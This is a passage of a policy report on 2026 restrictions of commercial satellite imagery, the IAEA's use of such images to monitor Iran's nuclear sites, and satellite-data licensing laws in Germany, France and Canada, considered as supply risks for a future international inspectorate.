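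Humanitarian groups could ask Planet for an exception, since their work often meets the tests of urgency and public interest, but they would have needed to know where to look. Logan Williams of Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, said that Planet's wide and frequent coverage had helped his team find new stories as well as check known ones. Releasing images case by case does little to help investigators find events they haven't already heard about.

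Journalists learned a surprising amount from Europe's free Copernicus images. The New York Times used them to show how widely Israel had destroyed towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters found a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres near Iran's Kharg Island. Bellingcat mapped damage in Iran and the Gulf with a tool based on radar data from Copernicus' Sentinel-1 satellite.

These subjects are all large, and Copernicus images are too coarse for smaller ones. In HeadTopics' *Satelliti e Iran*, Joseph Clark of The Economist gives the example of counting the people at an aid distribution point in Gaza.

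Governments can also restrict public satellites or stop funding them. The Trump administration has withdrawn funding for the next satellite in NASA's Landsat series, a long-running source of free images, and has told NASA to study whether companies could take over the mission. According to CJR, researchers warned that this could expose Landsat to the same pressures as Planet.

### Whether the business went elsewhere

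Another objection is that customers will buy from sellers Washington cannot influence. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the same areas, NEWSru.co.il reports. Experts quoted by Abdel-Ghani expected American companies to become less competitive without any gain in security. If they are right, the restrictions will also reduce Washington's influence over time, because it can't count on a company to grant its requests if that company neither holds a US licence nor wants US government contracts.

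American sanctions, such as those imposed in May on MizarVision and two other Chinese firms, may slow the move to Chinese sellers. A Western newspaper or an international body might hesitate to buy from a firm that could be sanctioned next.

Planet's accounts show no damage so far. Its revenue from May to July was 58% higher than a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business*. The restrictions were in force for at least part of that quarter. Will Marshall, the chief executive, said defence was driving the company's biggest boom.

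That growth could easily have occurred even if the customers who lost access had left. News organisations and aid groups probably account for a small part of Planet's revenue, so a few new defence contracts could make up for their departure. Some of the new business may even come from distrust of American sellers, since a state that controls its own satellite does not have to worry that Planet will withhold images. Marshall said that governments increasingly wanted to buy whole satellites, and Planet has agreements with Japan, Germany and Sweden to build and launch satellites and then hand over control.

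### How voluntary the withholding was

Planet changed its explanation between March and April. In March, it said it had decided on the 14-day delay after consulting experts inside and outside government. A spokesperson said no government had required the delay and called it "Planet's decision." In April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold images of the area indefinitely. According to TheWrap, Planet attributed the request to "safety and operational security reasons" but still described its compliance as voluntary.

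Planet's two statements could both be true if the government advised the company in March and made a firm request in April. In July, Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* still repeated Planet's earlier statement that its decision had not resulted from a government request, although Planet had since acknowledged one.

Vantor consistently described its controls as its own, though its wording varied. In March, it told The Spokesman-Review that no government had mandated them. In April, it told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it, and told Gohd that the controls were not a response to "a specific U.S. government request". In May, it told CJR that it had received no explicit requests.

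The statement to Reuters is hard to reconcile with Planet's claim that the government had asked every provider. The other statements are easier to reconcile with it, because they don't rule out general advice from the government. Rudich reports that American intelligence officials confirmed giving companies guidance on sensitive areas. Vantor has withheld images of American bases for years. If its policy already followed the government's guidance, officials may not have needed to ask for anything more in April.

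The Pentagon would not say whether it had asked companies to restrict images. The National Security Council did not respond to CJR, and the Commerce Department, which issues the licences, declined to comment.

Critics argue that a company cannot freely refuse a request from its regulator and largest customer. Rudich reports that American defence and intelligence agencies supply up to 59% of some operators' revenue. Breaking Defense says that contracts make many American imaging companies, and a few allied ones with American subsidiaries, "beholden" to the intelligence agencies. An operator in Tier 2 or 3 also knows that if it refuses a request, the government could issue a binding order.

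The companies reply, in effect, that responsible sellers would restrict such images anyway. A company can decide without government direction that it should not help someone bomb an American barracks. Vantor says it has long reserved the right to restrict images during a conflict. Planet said its March delay was meant to protect people and its April policy was meant to balance the needs of all its stakeholders.

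This reply is more convincing for March than for April. A company worried about targeting might well have chosen March's temporary delay. April's indefinite hold followed a government request, adopted the government's terms and went further than Planet had thought necessary a month earlier. No company has publicly refused such a request, so outsiders don't know what would happen to one that did, and that uncertainty is a reason to comply.

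Governments also make such requests of companies they do not license. In May 2024, Ukraine, which had no power over the companies' licences, announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because it feared that Russia would use them. CJR notes that Planet and Maxar had also restricted images after the Gaza war began in 2023. Nathaniel Raymond of Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab called the 2026 limits "business as usual" and said the only difference was that the public now knew about them.

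An informal restriction on imagery can be worse for customers than a government directive. A directive should cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary, and a cabinet member has to approve it. Planet's informal restriction covered several countries for as long as the war lasted, and no official publicly took responsibility for it.

A seller that withholds images voluntarily cannot tell its customers that the law left it no choice, as a seller under a directive can. An inspectorate whose contract guaranteed delivery might therefore be able to claim damages, unless the contract let the seller refuse orders on security grounds. Vantor's policy suggests that some contracts might allow this.

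### Proposals in Congress

During the summer, Congress began to consider making some of these informal restrictions formal. The proposal is part of the annual bill that authorises spending on the intelligence agencies, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which was introduced in the House as H.R. 9624 on 9 July. The House Intelligence Committee amended the bill and approved it by voice vote on 20 July, according to BillTrack50's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

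The House Intelligence Committee's summary of the approved bill (2026) lists a measure to "enforce restrictions" on imaging companies under contract with the US government. The restrictions would stop them from making sensitive imagery available to the public if it could harm national security. The summary does not define "sensitive", specify who would decide, or state how long a restriction could last.

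The committee also asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry. Abdel-Ghani describes the plan as covering companies with government contracts, while NEWSru.co.il reports that it would cover the whole industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. The committee may well intend to carry out the measure in its summary through this request. ICEYE seems to have read the bill that way, because it told Payload that the Director of National Intelligence would need to give companies "a seat at the table" when building an oversight process.

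A rule based on contracts would apply to companies that shutter control does not cover. Tier 1 operators do not have to obey limited-operations directives, but many of them presumably sell to the US government, as do foreign companies licensed by other states. A Finnish company could have to withhold images under an American contract, or give up the contract, even though its own government had no objection to their release.

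Payload concluded that the bill would effectively end the companies' ability to regulate themselves. The bill would not affect a company without American government contracts, but few of the important American sellers lack such contracts. Most of these sellers did not respond to Payload's request for comment, though Vantor said it was reviewing the bill. The companies could also benefit from the bill, because other provisions encourage intelligence agencies to use commercial images more.

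The rule's effect on inspectorates would depend largely on the meaning of "to the public". A confidential sale to an international body is arguably not a release to the public, so inspectors might still be able to buy images that newspapers could not. But officials could object that the body's staff come from many countries, including adversaries of the United States, and that its reports might reproduce the images. Unless the final text or the plan exempts inspectorates, a cautious company would probably ask the government before selling to one.

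After the committee approved the measure, it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. The Senate Intelligence Committee has produced a separate bill, S. 4615, described in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The two chambers would have to agree on a single text.

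## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a customer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest thing to a working example of an inspectorate that buys commercial imagery. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of all the bombed sites, so the agency has had to monitor those sites mainly through satellite images. In 2026, American companies restricted images of Iran. The agency still obtained at least one very recent image while a restriction was in force, but its reports don't explain how.

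### From spy satellites to commercial images

The agency's inspectors originally concentrated on the nuclear material and buildings that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, and the agency began to look harder for undeclared sites. Satellite images were an obvious way to find them, but only governments had sharp ones.

In February 1993, American officials showed spy-satellite pictures of North Korea's nuclear centre at Yongbyon to the agency's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work. The pictures suggested that North Korea had disguised nuclear waste sites. The Board asked for access to the sites, and North Korea refused. The agency's case was strong, but it depended on pictures that one member state had selected. The agency could buy its own sharp images only after Space Imaging launched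 the Ikonos satellite in 1999, and it set up a unit to analyse them soon afterwards.

The agency's legal basis for using these images comes from the safeguards agreements that countries must sign with it if they joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), such an agreement requires a government to declare all its stocks of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities. It also empowers the agency to detect undeclared materials and activities, which it could hardly do using only what the government tells it. The agreement does not need to give the agency a special right to buy images, because buying them requires nothing from the inspected state.

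Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency broader access to information and places. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, but the agency has continued to cite satellite images in its reports on Iran. In practice, then, the agency's use of imagery does not depend on the protocol.

### How an image becomes a request for access

The agency's handling of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, in central Iran, shows how it uses satellite images. Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium there. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. The uranium in the tunnels was enriched to as much as 60%, and weapons typically need about 90%. In February 2026 the agency confirmed for the first time that this uranium had been stored there, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow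 inspections*.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) reports that analysts then saw "regular vehicular activity" around the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images. They must have used several images, because a single image cannot show that vehicles come regularly.

On 6 February the agency told Iran what it had seen and asked to inspect the tunnels and count the material inside. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and that it could not be expected to carry out safeguards normally. The agency's summary of the reply includes no objection to the use of satellite images. Three weeks later, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board and the UN Security Council about the vehicles.

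The agency could describe the commercial images to Iran and every member of the Board without exposing anyone's spy satellite. The images gave the agency a specific reason to ask for access and made Iran's refusal look worse, but they could not make Iran open the tunnels. The agency had warned on 29 January that without declarations and access it could not conclude that nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use.

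The agency's public reports on Iran reveal little about how it buys images, describing the source only as "commercially-available satellite imagery". The June 2026 report does not name a seller or give the number of images, a price, or any contract terms that would show whether a seller could refuse an order.

High image prices are unlikely to stop the agency from monitoring Iran by satellite. In September 2025, the IAEA (2025) put the cost of applying Iran's Additional Protocol and checking its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal at €10.4 million a year. Buying one image a week of each of ten Iranian sites, at $300 an image, would cost $156,000 a year, less than 2% of that amount. Airbus charged journalists roughly the same price per image during the 2026 war. Urgent orders and daily coverage would cost more, and analysts would add to the bill.

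### What images of Iran established

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the agency stopped its inspections that day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Commercial images became a substitute almost at once. The agency used them in June to assess the bomb damage for the Board and the Security Council. In September, the IAEA (2025) reported that it was still using commercial images and open sources to follow developments at Iran's nuclear sites.

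By late February 2026, inspectors had visited all but one of the 13 declared facilities that the attacks had not affected. The exception was a power plant in the early stages of construction. Iran still gave them no access to the bombed sites. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time. Its next inspection in Iran was on 1 June, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

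The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, covers the months in between. The table combines its imagery findings with those from February.

| When the agency reported or saw it | Site | What the images showed | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Isfahan tunnels | Regular vehicle traffic at the entrance | What the vehicles carried |
| February report | Natanz and Fordow | Activity at bombed enrichment plants | The nature and purpose of the activity |
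| 3 March | Natanz | Damaged entrance buildings at the main enrichment plant | The state of the material below ground |
| After attacks on 12 and 21 March | Natanz | Damage to more buildings, none of them nuclear | Whether enrichment had stopped |
| After attacks in March and April | Bushehr | A damaged structure about 350 m from the reactor | Little, since inspectors visited in June |
| 29 March | Khondab | Severe damage to the heavy-water plant | Whether Iran had stopped all heavy-water work |

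The dates given for the second round of damage at Natanz are the dates on which Iran told the agency about attacks. Analysts learned from Iran's messages where to look at Natanz, Bushehr and Khondab, and used the images to check what Iran had said. This worked well because Iran wanted the agency to know about the attacks, but it had no such reason to help with the uranium.

Satellite images show damage to buildings well, and they also show when somebody has returned to a site that should be empty. But in both cases the agency already knew what the site was for, because its inspectors had been inside or Iran had declared it. It would have learned much less from an image of lorries outside an unfamiliar tunnel.

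### What the images could not settle

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the June 2025 attacks began. If enriched further, that would be enough for 10 nuclear weapons by the agency's measure. The agency based the estimate on Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and plant operating records. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the uranium. The agency did not use satellite images to make the estimate and cannot use them to update it.

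The material is too small to follow from orbit. Iran keeps it as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and about five times as dense as water. Packed together, the whole stock would fill about 130 litres, less than an ordinary oil drum. Iran must keep it in separate containers, because too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, but a few lorries could still carry all of it. An analyst using the best commercial images, which have a resolution of 30 cm, could see the lorries but not their contents.

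The agency can say much more about Iran's buildings than about its uranium. In its June report, it said it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them.

In March, Grossi said the agency believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). That belief is reasonable because inspectors knew the uranium had been stored there, but regular traffic at the entrance could mean that Iran was removing uranium, repairing the tunnels or protecting the entrance against another attack.

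Underground sites are hard to monitor by satellite even when the state admits they exist. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in the tunnel complex, but 17 months of satellite images had not confirmed this.

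Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran has been building a large underground facility about a mile south of Natanz, raises a similar difficulty. *Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the facility's purpose is hard to determine from images alone. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, agreed that images were not enough and called for inspectors to visit, although his government was keeping them out.

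Delay matters because the agency aims to detect within one month whether enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon has been diverted. Inspectors should therefore normally check such material every month, as PBS News notes in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. Satellite images arrive far more often than that, but they show doors and roofs rather than the material.

### Whether the 2026 restrictions reached the agency

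On 9 March, Planet began delaying new images of Iran by 14 days, and on 4 April it made its restrictions indefinite. Vantor limited who could buy images of parts of the Middle East. Neither company has publicly said how it treated the agency, so the dates in the agency's own report are the best available evidence.

The first of them doesn't help. Analysts saw the damaged entrance buildings at Natanz on 3 March, before Planet had restricted anything.

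The second is more informative. Iran told the IAEA that an attack had hit the heavy-water plant at Khondab on 27 March. Two days later, the agency saw severe damage there in commercial images. The plant had also suffered damage in June 2025, but the agency clearly presented this damage as new, so the image must have been at most about two days old. A customer who relied on Planet's commercial archive would not have had such an image on 29 March, because the 14-day delay applied to it. The indefinite hold announced on 4 April then covered it too.

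The agency could have got such a picture in several ways:

- It could have bought the image from Airbus, which was still selling to journalists, or from another foreign company.
- It could have bought it from Vantor, which promised the press images of Iran without delay and may have treated the agency at least as well.
- It could have received it from Planet, if it had a contract that the archive delay did not cover.
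- A member state could have passed on a commercial image that it had bought.

Nothing in the report favours one of these over the others. Even a free Copernicus image might have shown severe damage to a large industrial plant, though it would be odd to call such an image "commercially-available". The Khondab observation rules out a complete blackout in late March but does not show that any American company made an exception for the agency.

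There is less evidence for the period after 4 April, when Planet's delay became an indefinite hold. The June report contains no imagery finding dated later than that. Iran reported an attack on the Bushehr site as late as 27 April, but the agency did not say when it saw the damaged structure, so the image could be from March.

More recently, a diplomatic source told AFP that the agency had detected "no more movement" at key sites such as Isfahan and Natanz since the war began (*UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, Space War, 4 June). If that is right, the agency was probably still receiving images of those sites in the spring.

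The strength of the statement depends on how many images there were and how sharp they were. If analysts had a sharp image every day, they could be fairly confident that no large operation had taken place. If they had only one a fortnight, a convoy could have come and gone between images. Coarse images would be weaker evidence still, since a 10 m lorry is only about one pixel long in the best Copernicus images. The source did not specify how often the agency had looked or how sharp its images were.

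Others were still getting some usable images. The same AFP article relays a CNN report that satellite images showed Iran had cleared 50 of 69 bombed tunnel entrances at 18 underground missile bases. An American news organisation could evidently follow this work, so it would be surprising if a UN agency could not. But CNN's images may have come from a seller that did not take part in the restrictions, and the agency may not have used that seller.

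In the June report, the agency complained repeatedly about Iran but not about its supply of images. This is weak evidence that it had no trouble getting them, because any complaint would have been aimed at American companies and indirectly at the United States, which has a seat on the Board and was at war with Iran. Grossi might well have preferred to raise the matter privately.

The report's thin account of the uranium is not good evidence of missing images either, because the agency evidently chose to leave some things out. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a private research group in Washington, criticised the report for giving much less detail about the uranium's location than Grossi had given in interviews. The report also left out other places where the material might be buried, such as Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain.

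Accounts of the November report add little. Interfax (2026), the Russian news agency, said the report cited satellite images of "regular" vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels. The phrase is almost identical to the one in the February report and could repeat the finding of 6 February, so it does not show that the IAEA was getting new images in the autumn. CNA's account, which comes from Reuters, mentions neither a supplier nor an interruption.

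The public record doesn't show how the agency obtained its images in 2026. It may have had an exemption, bought from other sellers or gone without some images it wanted.

### UNOSAT, another international customer

The United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) needs images for a different purpose from the IAEA's. It maps floods, refugee camps and war damage for UN agencies and aid organisations, and publishes much of its work.

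UNOSAT gets images from several kinds of supplier. Its Gaza assessment in 2014 used Airbus images. After natural disasters, it can get free images through the International Charter "Space and Major Disasters", an arrangement among space agencies. During the Syrian war, some of its maps used DigitalGlobe images that the US State Department had provided under the US government's licence. This put UNOSAT in much the same position as Ukraine in 2025, because another government held the contract and could have stopped sharing the images.

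The 2026 restrictions affected humanitarian organisations, according to Antena 3's *Orientul Mijlociu, „în beznă” după ce o firmă americană a restricționat imaginile*, a Romanian summary of BBC reporting. Bill Greer of Common Space told the BBC that an indefinite blackout directly reduced these organisations' ability to plan evacuations and assess damage. Planet would not tell the BBC how large the restricted area was. The BBC's access to Planet's portal suggested that it covered most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza.

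The article doesn't name UNOSAT, so it doesn't show whether the centre lost access to images. UNOSAT seems more exposed to this kind of restriction than the nuclear agency. It needs recent images of whole cities in places where American allies are fighting, while the agency can do much of its work in Iran with images of a few known sites. UNOSAT also publishes maps that anyone can download. A company that wants to control the spread of its images has more reason to worry about these maps than about an agency report that describes the images in words.

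UNOSAT benefits from publishing its maps because they normally name the satellite and the date of each image, which lets outsiders notice when a supplier disappears or the images get older. The nuclear agency's reports do not provide this record, which is why it is so hard to tell what happened to its image supply in 2026.

### What a new inspectorate would lack

The agency's strongest protection in Iran was probably political. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States declared their "full support" for its work in a joint statement to the Board in September (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The American government licenses Vantor and Planet, and France is home to Airbus, so two of the four have influence over the main Western sellers of sharp optical images.

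Those governments also wanted the agency to look at Iran. The United States had gone to war partly over Iran's nuclear programme, and President Trump was demanding that Iran's enriched uranium be destroyed. Cutting off the agency's images would have made the uranium harder to find. Washington therefore has a reason to help the agency in Iran, but it might not help with an inspection it dislikes. An inspectorate for AI would probably want to look at data centres in the United States.

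The agency could also interpret its images using knowledge that a new body would not have. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the agency and that inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025. They knew which tunnels held uranium and which buildings at Natanz led to the underground halls. When the images became their only source, they could compare them with years of notes. If a supplier cut off a new inspectorate in its first year, the inspectorate would have no current images and little idea of what the old ones showed.

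An image is also more useful to the agency because it can act on the image under a safeguards agreement. Iran had accepted an obligation to let inspectors in, so when an image showed vehicles at a tunnel, the agency could formally request access and then report Iran's refusal to the Board and the Security Council. A new inspectorate would have this power only if its founding agreement provided it. Otherwise, a state that objected to an image could say that the inspectors had misread it and do nothing more.

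The agency depends on its members for money. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million of the €10.4 million that monitoring Iran cost each year, and at the end of August 2025 members had pledged enough for only five more months. The agency also has no imaging satellites, so it depends on commercial sellers for images. A new inspectorate would depend on them too, but would start without long-standing supporters to complain if a seller stopped supplying it.

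## Licensing rules in Europe, Canada, Asia and Israel

A customer who can't get an image from an American company can try a seller licensed elsewhere, but the other main imaging countries can also stop sales. Germany makes companies check every request against fixed rules before delivering anything. France lets companies sell after a declaration but can restrict them at any time. Canada puts conditions in the licence and lets ministers interrupt the service. China can also use its influence as a part-owner of one of the country's biggest imaging companies.

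### Germany's check on each request

Political and military crises once disrupted some German companies' sales of high-resolution images, making those sales hard to plan, according to Gerhard's *Sicherheitsinteressen in der Erdfernerkundung* (2008). The *Satellite Data Security Act* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2007, with English translation), which took effect in December 2007, was meant to give the companies a predictable procedure.

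The Act applies to German companies, foreign companies with their head office in Germany, and satellites commanded from German soil. It covers only "high-grade" satellites, which the government defines in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zum Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz* (2008). An optical satellite counts if it can take images at a resolution of 2.5 m or finer, and a radar satellite if it can reach 3 m. The operator needs one licence to run the satellite, and whoever first distributes its data needs another.

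Before filling an order, the seller must carry out a "sensitivity check". If the request turns out to be sensitive, the seller needs a permit from BAFA, the federal office that handles export controls. Under the ordinance, a request is sensitive if any of the following is true:

- **Ground station:** the data would go to a receiving station in one of 22 listed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Stations run by NATO, the EU, their members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland don't count.
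- **Place:** the image is 2.5 m or finer and shows one of 26 listed territories.
- **Sharpness, delay and recipient:** the image is 1.2 m or finer, the seller would deliver it less than five days after capture, and the customer is not on a list of approved recipients.
- **Type of sensor:** the data come from a thermal infrared sensor or from one that records a large number of narrow colour bands.

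The third test also covers some coarser radar data, with a resolution between 1.2 and 2.5 m, if the data preserve the phase of the radio waves. Phase is the point each wave had reached in its cycle when it returned, and comparing it between two passes can reveal very small ground movements.

Requests from German military and intelligence agencies never count as sensitive. Images of Antarctica and the far north of the Arctic are exempt from the location and resolution tests.

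The seller has no discretion in the check. *National Data Security Policy for Space-Based Remote Sensing Systems*, a German Space Agency presentation (Schneider and Stahl, 2021), describes it as an algorithm that uses only the details of the order, such as place, time and resolution. Nobody has to look at the image, and companies typically automate the check.

### What the German rules mean for a customer

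Suppose a research group orders a 50 cm radar image of a building site in Texas and wants it the same day. The seller needs a permit because the image is sharp, recent and for a customer not on the approved list. If the group waits five days, the seller can deliver the image without a permit. The group could also get a 2 m image without phase data immediately.

The test for the 26 listed territories ignores both the age of the image and the identity of the buyer. The territories include Israel and the Palestinian territories, Ukraine, Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Cyprus. A ten-year-old image of Cyprus at 2 m would therefore need a permit even if the customer were the Dutch army. Germany is stricter about Israel than the United States in one way, because American companies can sell 0.5 m images of Israel without asking permission, but more flexible in another, because BAFA can permit images at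 any resolution.

Iran, Russia, China and the United States are not on the list of territories. In March 2026, when Planet was holding its own images for 14 days, a German seller could therefore have delivered an image of Iran to a newspaper after five days without a permit. German sellers may not have done so, since a company can withhold more than the law requires.

The approved recipients are the military, intelligence and police authorities of NATO, the EU, their member states, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland. The International Atomic Energy Agency and aid organisations are not on the list. A listed authority can authorise someone else to order images on its behalf if they promise to use the images only for that authority. An inspectorate authorised by a member state in this way would be collecting images for that state rather than for itself.

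If an inspectorate needs a permit, the seller can apply for each image or ask for a collective permit. BAFA should decide on an individual application within a month, so for most of the world, waiting five days would usually be quicker than applying. A collective permit covers an indefinite number of sensitive requests from the same customer for up to about three years. It would suit a body that watches the same sites for a long time, and it would cover both fresh images and images of listed territories. But BAFA must reserve the right to revoke a collective permit, so it doesn't guarantee supply in a crisis.

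On paper, the test for a permit favours the customer, because BAFA must grant one unless delivery would endanger Germany's vital security interests, disturb the "peaceful co-existence of nations" or substantially impair Germany's foreign relations. The foreign relations ground leaves the most room for refusal. If a powerful ally objected to images of its facilities, officials could argue that delivering them would damage relations.

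Refusals seem to be uncommon. Schneider and Stahl reported that most transactions were not sensitive, though this depended on a company's customers, and that BAFA usually had to refuse only a small part of permit requests. Their presentation gives no figures, and they work for an agency that helps run the system. BAFA applies internal criteria that are probably classified, so a customer can predict whether a request will need a permit but not whether BAFA will grant it.

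The seller must also verify the customer's identity and obtain the names and usual places of residence of the people who will handle the data. It must keep records of the request, the target area and the delivery for at least five years and show them to BAFA on demand. BAFA can pass personal data and business secrets to other German authorities to avert a security danger, and in some circumstances to the foreign intelligence service. An inspectorate that used a German supplier would have to assume that the German government could find out which sites it was examining.

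### How Germany could tighten access

BAFA can temporarily forbid an operator to transmit data or a seller to distribute it. The Act presents these bans as a way to make companies meet their obligations, so they look more like penalties for breaking the rules than general shutter control. A German company that was following the rules could argue that BAFA had no grounds for a ban.

The German government can more easily restrict imagery of an area by adding a country to the list of territories, after which every image of that country at 2.5 m or finer needs a permit. This requires an ordinance agreed among the ministries for the economy, defence, foreign affairs and the interior, but not the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. The government last replaced the lists of territories and ground stations in October 2023. Such changes are at least public, so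 a customer would know about them.

Companies must also fill the German federal government's orders before anyone else's if NATO's mutual-defence clause applies, if Germany is under attack or in a formally declared state of tension, or if its soldiers or diplomats abroad are in danger. The government pays roughly the average market price and owes nothing more. As with the American priority contracts, other customers get whatever satellite time is left.

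These rules cover only the first sale of the data. According to Schneider and Stahl, they generally do not apply to resellers, although the conditions on the first sale can affect later customers indirectly. The sensitivity check also does not apply to images from foreign satellites, so UP42, a reseller in Berlin, can offer 30 cm images from French and Israeli satellites without running the check.

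In the lobbying paper *Satelliten-Lizenzierung in Deutschland* (2026), Planet Labs' German subsidiary proposes two changes to relax Germany's rules. The first would move the threshold for a high-grade satellite from 2.5 m to 25 cm, since several foreign companies already sell images at 30 cm. The second would replace the sensitivity check with a blacklist of people, states and organisations. Planet argues that checking every picture is a disproportionate burden for a company that transmits terabytes a day.

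The complaint about the threshold is convincing, because the Act requires the government to take account of comparable data on international markets when it writes the ordinance, yet the optical threshold is eight times as coarse as the best images on sale. The complaint about the burden is weaker. An automated check of order details should cost little per image even for a large company, and the paperwork and delay for sensitive requests are a larger problem. Planet has a commercial interest in both points because it is opening a satellite factory in Berlin and may want to license satellites in Europe.

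An inspectorate would probably gain from a blacklist, since it could buy freely unless the German government named it a threat. But Planet advertises that the government could update the list quickly and fit it into a Europe-wide restriction during a crisis. Lobbyregister's *Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz* (2026), the official entry for Planet's campaign, notes that German ministries are negotiating a national space law, which would be an obvious opportunity to make such changes.

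### France

French law matters to more customers than German law, because France is home to Airbus's Pléiades, Pléiades Neo and SPOT satellites. The main statute is the *LOI n° 2008-518 du 3 juin 2008 relative aux opérations spatiales* (Légifrance, 2008). It regulates satellites and their data separately and lets the government intervene in each.

The data rules apply to a "primary operator", meaning anyone who programs a satellite's observations or receives its data. If the activity takes place in France and meets technical criteria based on the type, origin and precision of the data, the operator must declare it in advance but does not need permission. The state must then ensure that the activity does not harm France's fundamental interests, including its defence, foreign policy and international commitments. It can impose restrictions "at any time" to protect those interests.

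A government decree of June 2009 filled in the details, as the ministry explained in its answer to a parliamentary question (Warsmann's *Question écrite n° 37957*, 2008). The decree sets the technical criteria, specifies the available restrictions, and gives the decisions to the Secretary-General for National Defence, a senior official who works for the prime minister, with a commission of several ministries to assist. In the United States, by comparison, only a cabinet member can decide on an order to stop imaging.

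An operator that ignores a restriction, or never files its declaration, faces up to three years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The data provisions do not require the government to consult the company first, publish the restriction or set an end date, and they include nothing on compensation. An affected company could presumably challenge a restriction in the administrative courts, but a customer might learn of it only when an order failed.

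The government can also exert control by regulating the satellite itself. A French company needs authorisation to control a satellite in orbit, and the authorisation can include conditions to protect national defence. Officials can also give the operator instructions at any time, for defence reasons or to keep France's international commitments. They must consult the operator before giving these instructions unless there is immediate danger. They can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the operation appears likely to compromise defence.

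In normal times, an Airbus customer therefore faces fewer legal hurdles than a customer of a German radar company. France's 2008 law has no list of approved buyers or sensitive countries, and no waiting period. Airbus must still obey sanctions and export controls, and may have rules of its own. In a crisis, however, an Airbus customer has less protection, because the French law, unlike the German rules, does not specify in advance which requests need a permit.

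In 2001, France's defence ministry restricted SPOT's images of Afghanistan, which shows how France might use such a power. The present law, which dates from 2008, gives a similar restriction a clearer legal basis and adds criminal penalties. No restriction under this law is publicly known, and Airbus kept selling to journalists during the 2026 war.

An inspectorate that built a receiving station in France would be a primary operator under the law and might have to declare its activity, unless France had granted it an exemption. The law also requires the state to protect France's "international commitments", so an agreement that obliged France to let inspectors buy images would carry weight in a decision about restricting them. It would not settle the decision, because the state must also protect national defence.

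### Canada

Canada modelled its controls partly on American ones. In 1999 it announced a policy under which the government reserved the right to approve satellite systems, use shutter control and claim priority access to data. In June 2000 it signed an agreement with the United States about RADARSAT-2, a commercial radar satellite. The agreement called on Canada to turn the policy into law and to control its commercial satellites in a way "comparable" to the American system.

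The Government of Canada's *Remote Sensing Space Systems Act* (2005), which Parliament has not amended since 2007, requires a licence and restricts the distribution of data, according to openparliament.ca's summary of the Act. Many of the limits on who may receive which data are in the licence rather than in a public ordinance like Germany's, so a customer may have to ask the company what it is allowed to sell.

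The ministers' main powers are in sections 14 and 15 of the Act. Section 14 lets the foreign minister order a company to interrupt or restrict its service for a period to protect Canada's international relations or obligations. The defence minister can do the same to protect the country's defence or its forces. Section 15 lets ministers order a company to give the Canadian government priority. Both powers remain in the Government of Canada's version of the Act current to June 2026.

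The foreign minister can also change a licence's conditions without a request from the company, which the American government cannot do. The minister can cancel a licence on broad grounds, including national security, the safety of Canadian forces and the conduct of international relations. The minister must notify the company first.

No order to interrupt service is publicly known. For a buyer looking for a supplier independent of Washington, the 2000 agreement is probably a bigger concern than the powers. It was designed to prevent Canadian satellites from being used to get around American controls, though it does not make Canada copy every American order.

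### Finland, Japan, India and Israel

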